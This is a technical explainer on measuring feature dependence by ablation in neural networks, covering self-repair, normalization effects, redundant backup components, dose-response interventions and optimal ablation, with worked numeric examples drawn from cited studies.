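An ablation report is most informative when it shows the distribution of drops across inputs. An average drop of 0.1 could be a drop of 0.1 on every image, or a drop of 10 on one image in 100 and no drop on the rest. Only the drop of 10 is likely to change a confident prediction.

Pairing also makes the average far more precise. Suppose the margins of 50 images have a standard deviation of 3 in each run, while the drops have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the average drop is 0.2/√50 = 0.028. Treating the normal and ablated runs as unrelated samples would give 0.6, because the standard error would then include the variation between images. The control comparison is also paired. It subtracts the matched feature's drop from the chosen feature's drop for each image and calculates the interval from these differences.

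An interval can't account for effects that the sample missed. If a latent is active on 1% of inputs, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of including none of them. Every measured drop would then be zero, and so would both ends of an interval obtained by resampling. For ablation to zero, one can instead use

average drop = share of inputs where the latent is active × average drop on those inputs

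Estimating the share of active inputs requires no ablations, so a researcher can use a very large sample. Estimating the average drop on active inputs requires a random sample of them, not just those that activate the feature most strongly.

### Would another SAE give the same drop?

Even a precise average may describe only one SAE. Li's experiment, in which 12% to 70% of ablation effects carried over to an SAE trained from another random seed, also tested how far chance could explain the matches. Li paired latents one to one so that their directions agreed as closely as possible. If δ is the change in the image encoder's output from ablating the original latent and δ′ the change from ablating its match, the error is

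error = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

summed over images. A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Latents per SAE | Matched pairs that pass | Latents that pass in all four other SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
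| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No latent passed when Li paired it with a latent from an SAE whose directions were left random, or when Li shuffled the matches between trained latents. The agreement is therefore real, but far from universal. The SAEs with the fewest active latents per position had the highest pass rate, but the settings also differ in other ways, so sparsity may not be the reason.

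Some matches fail because two latents can point in the same direction but respond to different parts of an image. Comparing what the two latents added at the layer itself predicted the result correctly for about 99% of pairs, more than comparing their directions did. Li also tried replacing the single match with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE. In the best setting, this raised passes only from 1,790 to 1,852 of 2,560, so most failures don't seem to come from one latent splitting into several.

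Passing this test doesn't guarantee a similar margin drop. Suppose the output has two dimensions and the margin depends only on the first. If one ablation changes the output by (−1, 10) and its match changes it by (1, 10), the error is 4/101, or about 0.04, which easily passes. But the first ablation lowers the margin and the second raises it. To find out whether a margin drop is stable, a researcher has to train a second SAE, ablate the matched latent and measure the margin again.

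## When do the drops understate or overstate dependence?

Both drops can understate a classifier's dependence on a feature when another part of the model can perform the same function. They can overstate it when the replacement value disrupts the model beyond removing the feature.

### Redundant features

Take a classifier in which either of two features, P and Q, is enough to raise the correct class's logit from 0 to 3, while the rival's logit stays at 0. This is an OR gate, and a single ReLU can produce it. If P and Q are each 0 or 1,

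f_y = 3 × [1 − ReLU(1 − P − Q)]

On an input where both features are active, ablation gives:

| | True-class logit | Margin | Either drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 3 | 3 | |
| P removed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Q removed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A researcher who ablates one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the whole margin depends on having at least one of them. Gradients don't reveal this dependence either, because the ReLU is off when both features are active, so small changes to P or Q have no effect. Such redundancy may partly explain why removing single latents had so little effect in Sharma's aircraft study.

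### Self-repair in language models

In language models, later layers often offset some of the loss from an ablation by changing their output. Researchers measure this self-repair by comparing the drop with the component's direct effect, which is what the component adds to the logit when everything else keeps its normal value.

*The Hydra Effect* reported the pattern in 2023 after ablating whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add more to the top token's logit than it normally did. Some later MLP layers that normally lower that logit also lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer with a direct effect of 2 would show a drop of only about 0.6. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts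 of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

The same paper has a toy model with two ways to get a total effect of zero. A component x normally equals the input u, and the output is x + f. With erasure, f is always −x, so the output is 0 whether or not x is ablated. With self-repair, f is 0 when x is intact and u when x is ablated, so the output is always u. The drop is zero in both cases. This seems right for erasure, since x never affected the output, but it understates dependence for self-repair, where x produces the whole output in the normal run.

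Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where DE is the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit. Here Δ means after minus before, the opposite of a drop. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it changes the logit by −0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

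Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair in every model tested, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. There is therefore no standard factor for scaling up a measured drop.

Some of the self-repair came from individual MLP neurons that partly cancel a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response to the head. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit drops by 0.3, which is the head's net effect on it.

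### How normalization shrinks a drop

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to the model's final normalization step. Let R be the last activation vector before that step, w the output weight vector for the correct token, and S the number the step divides by, which is proportional to the length of R. Leaving out constants,

logit = R·w / S

Now replace the output H of a head in the last layer with H′, and suppose that no other component reads it. R becomes R + H′ − H, and S becomes S′. The head's direct effect is H·w / S, so ΔDE = (H′ − H)·w / S, still using the original S. The new logit is

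(R + H′ − H)·w / S′ = (S/S′)·(logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation reduces the direct effect to zero. If S/S′ is 1.02, then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 10 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.31

The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the direct effect because it applies to the whole logit.

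The same factor rescales margins. For a fixed rival, subtracting the rival's formula from the correct token's gives

Δmargin = (S/S′ − 1)·margin + (S/S′)·ΔDE_margin

where DE_margin is the direct effect on the correct token minus the direct effect on the rival. If the rival's logit is 7 and the head adds nothing to it, the margin changes by 0.02 × 3 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.45. The margin drop is closer to the direct effect than the logit drop is, because the margin is smaller than the logit. The rival's logit also rises from 7 to 7.14, even though the head wasn't suppressing it.

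If S/S′ were about 1.053, the logit drop would be zero, but the margin drop would still be 0.37. Rescaling can't change the prediction, though, so it doesn't affect the flip rate, at least when the feature acts only through the final step.

S usually shrinks after an ablation, probably because a head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the activation. Rushing and Nanda checked one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S shrank on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

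Across many layers and models, they estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens. They treat this estimate as rough because they limited each token's share to between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values out of the average. They suggest either holding S at its normal value during the ablated run or avoiding zero ablation.

### Do later components switch on?

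A drop measured at one replacement value can't show whether a later component becomes active after the ablation or was already active and changed its contribution. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of the removed signal to find out. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact. In each model, they identified one or two "core" neurons that strongly affect whether it answers True or False.

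If a core neuron has the value a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner, let m be the midpoint of the two values and D = a(x′) − a(x) the difference. A dose λ sets the neuron to

a(λ) = m − λD/2

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component r contributed to the margin of the correct answer. Between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

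E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the contribution at the midpoint and γ_r is the slope. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, own_r is about −1.8 and γ_r is about −1.2. On the fitted line, this neuron lowers the margin by 2.9 in the normal run, by 1.8 when the core signal is removed, and by 0.6 when it is reversed. The neuron therefore counts against the correct answer in all three cases, and the intervention reduces this effect.

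Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. The proportions may not generalise, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights raise or lower words related to truth and falsity. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the contributions at ±½. Slightly curved lines predicted those contributions better, and the response flattened at more extreme doses. The evidence therefore favours a gradual but not exactly linear response over a sudden switch.

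Giving the core neurons their partner's values removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total margin, depending on the model, which is a large effect for one or two neurons. But the swap moves the neurons twice as far as setting them to the midpoint would, so removing the signal without reversing it would probably reduce the margin less.

### Why 4.5% and 30% can both be right

Ahmad and colleagues also checked normalization, using one later neuron in each of three models. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the neuron's contribution, which seems to conflict with the 30% reported in 2024.

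The two percentages apply to different quantities. Rushing and Nanda's formula scales the entire logit, so with a logit of 10, a factor of 1.02 adds 0.2, which is large compared with a direct effect of 0.5. The 2026 check scales only one neuron's contribution. If that contribution is −3, the same factor changes it by −0.06, which is small compared with a change of 1 or 2 logits and has the wrong sign to explain a recovery.

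The interventions also differ. Deleting a component's output usually shortens the activation vector, but swapping one ordinary value for another doesn't necessarily shorten it. When the core neurons took their partner's values, the scale changed by less than 3% in five of the six cases measured. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalization matters when researchers delete a component, so their 4.5% figure doesn't justify ignoring it after zero ablation.

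### Looking for backups by removing the main component first

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case that resembles the OR gate. On prompts of the John and Mary type, three heads in GPT-2 small do much of the copying of the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads, and removing these along with the main three does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

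After the main heads are removed, the backups' combined direct contribution to the logit difference rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their normal outputs to prevent this increase, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the increase does help preserve the answer.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures how much a component's effect grows once a chosen set has been removed. In terms of margin drops, for a set T and a candidate u,

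growth = [Δm(T and u removed) − Δm(T removed)] − Δm(u removed)

In the OR gate, with P as the chosen set and Q as the candidate, the growth is (3 − 0) − 0 = 3. For a feature that the classifier never uses, the growth is zero. Gong and colleagues measure the size of the change across all the logits instead of the margin, ignoring shifts common to all of them and giving more weight to tokens that are more likely. Their measure doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it doesn't show whether a component helps or hurts.

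They also prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In the OR gate, for example, Q has a zero gradient and a zero drop, just like an unused feature.

In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup head above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when Gong and colleagues first removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing. Holding normalization fixed raised it to 98%. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Growth correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation across the 12 was 0.12.

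Ahmad and colleagues tested the same circuit by varying the signal from two of the main heads. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. A head that normally lowers the correct name's logit had by far the steepest slope. Some of the apparent backup therefore comes from this head lowering the logit less as the main signal weakens, while other heads that already raise the logit raise it more.

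Neuron Shapley, an older method that Gong and colleagues cite, averages a component's effect over many sets of other removed components. In the OR gate, removing P has an effect of 0 if Q is present and 3 if it isn't, so P and Q each score 1.5. This avoids guessing which component to remove first, but it requires many more runs.

### Removing features in groups

Removing a group of features together can expose redundancy that single ablations miss, but a small joint drop doesn't prove that its members can compensate for one another. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small and found latents that respond when a particular name is the correct answer. Removing 15 of them together lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still scored the correct name higher on 98.4% of prompts. Munigety concludes that the latents contribute to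 the answer but aren't necessary, and that the model has redundant pathways.

The small average has a simpler explanation. Removing one latent lowered the logit difference by about 0.67 on prompts where that latent's name was the answer and hardly at all on the others. The ten most selective latents cover ten of the 16 names, so if every name is the answer equally often, removing all ten should lower the average by 0.67 × 10/16 = 0.42. The observed drop was 0.39. In effect, the experiment removed about one relevant latent per prompt, so it provides little evidence about whether these latents can replace one another. It does show that the model has plenty of other evidence for the answer, since a typical prompt still has a logit difference of about 3 without its name latent.

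A joint drop can also shrink as the group grows. In the deception experiment, Tiwari and colleagues removed more and more of the latents that ranked high for both the truth probe and the model's answer:

| Latents removed | Average signed margin | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.28 | 0% |
| 96 | 0.10 | 31% |
| 126 | 1.87 | 10% |

The last 30 latents mostly pushed in the opposite direction, so removing them undid much of the earlier effect. A researcher who tested only the full set of 126 would see a fall of 0.41 and miss the earlier fall of 2.18.

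The paper calls this quantity a "probe margin" but uses it to judge the model's confidence, so it is probably Logit(True) − Logit(False), not a classification margin. Its average was 0.10 because confident answers of True and False cancelled out, not because the model was undecided. The average absolute value stayed between 1.7 and 2.8 throughout.

### Features that need each other

An AND gate causes the opposite problem to an OR gate, because the drops from removing each feature separately add up to too much. Suppose the margin is 3 when P and Q are both active and 0 otherwise. Removing P, Q or both then gives a drop of 3. Each single drop correctly measures the effect of removing that feature alone, but adding them would attribute 6 logits to the two features when the margin is only 3. Single drops can be used to divide the margin among features only if the features' effects roughly add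 up.

### Damage from the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing a component's value: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Only the effect of deletion measures how much the model needed the original information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model into a state that never arose in training. For example, giving a landing-gear feature the value it takes on a Dash 8 removes evidence for a Boeing 747, but it also adds evidence for a Dash 8.

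Their solution is to replace the component's value with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises g(a)

where g(a) is the average difference between the model's normal output and its output with the component fixed at a. They measure the difference by KL divergence and search for a* by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean.

No replacement chosen independently of the input, including zero, mean and resample ablation, can give a lower average loss than a*. If the replacement is a random value A, its average loss is the average of g(A), which can't be lower than the smallest value of g, g(a*).

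Li and Janson compared the methods for every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, using prompts of the John and Mary type. The last column compares each method's ranking of these components with the ranking from a more careful replacement, which swaps a component's value for its value on the same prompt with different names.

| Method | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median) | Rank correlation with the name-swapping method |
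| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zero ablation therefore did about nine times as much damage as replacing the component's output with the best constant. Li and Janson attribute all of the extra damage to spoofing, since the best constant gives the model no more information about the particular input than zero does.

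Replacing a feature with the best constant can still understate dependence if the dataset is too narrow. If every photograph shows a Boeing 747, the best constant for a landing-gear feature is probably its usual value on a 747. That constant would supply the right answer, so the loss would hardly change. Mean ablation has the same weakness.

### The effect on margin drops

The 11.1% figure doesn't carry over to logit or margin drops, because optimal ablation minimises a loss. An invented neuron shows how much these drops can differ from the change in loss. The neuron has the value 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones, and it adds its value minus 4 to Logit(True) − Logit(False). The rest of the model adds 1 to the margin of the correct answer, so the normal margin is 3 on every statement. Half the statements are true, and the loss is minus the log-probability of the correct answer.

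| Replacement | Dose on true, false | Margin on true | Margin on false | Average margin drop | Average rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | −2, 2 | −3 | 5 | 2 | 1.48 |
| Mean (4) | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Random statement's value | 1 or −1 | 3 or −1 | 3 or −1 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Partner's value | −1, −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 1.26 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation produce the same average margin drop, but zero ablation raises the loss more than five times as much. Zero ablation reverses the signal on true statements and strengthens it on false ones, and these two errors cancel in the average margin. They don't cancel in the flip rate, since zero ablation makes the model wrong on every true statement and mean ablation changes no answers.

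The cancellation depends on the neuron's effect being linear and on the two answers being equally common. In a deep network, an unusual value can also disrupt later layers and shrink margins generally, which would add to the drop. Zero ablation can also understate dependence, by changing the final normalization and raising the logits that remain.

Mean ablation isn't always neutral for individual inputs. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses it produces for two of GPT-2 small's main name-copying heads. The median dose was about zero for both, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs for one head and 8% for the other. The dose is relative to the difference between a pair's two values, so a small change can produce an extreme dose when those values are close. Still, the results show that a researcher has little control over the size of the intervention on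 each prompt.

A quick check is to run the ablation twice, replacing the feature with its mean in one run and with its values from other inputs in the other. If the drops differ a lot, part of the result comes from the choice of replacement value.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A flipped prediction after one kind of ablation doesn't show that the prediction needs the feature's information, because spoofing may have caused the flip. Zero ablation of the invented neuron flips the answers on true statements, but fixing the neuron at 4 leaves every answer correct, so the correct answers don't require information about whether its value was 6 or 2. One constant that preserves the predictions on a varied dataset is enough to refute the claim that those predictions need the feature's information. The margin can still depend on the feature, as it does here.

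A drop of zero for one feature doesn't rule out that the classifier needs at least one feature from a group. In the OR gate, neither feature is necessary on its own, but at least one of them must be present.

To test sufficiency, a researcher restores a feature after removing the alternatives. In the OR gate, restoring P when both features are missing raises the margin from 0 to 3. In the AND gate, restoring P alone doesn't change the margin, even though P is necessary for the decision. Gong and colleagues cite work that combines removal and restoration because standard searches can omit redundant paths.

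If removing a group of features flips the decision, some of them may still be irrelevant. Restoring them one at a time helps identify the ones that matter. With P, Q and an unused feature removed from the OR gate, restoring either P or Q brings the margin back, but restoring the unused feature doesn't.

The result also applies only to the kind of input tested. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the name latents still responded almost as strongly, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 on prompts where its name was the answer.
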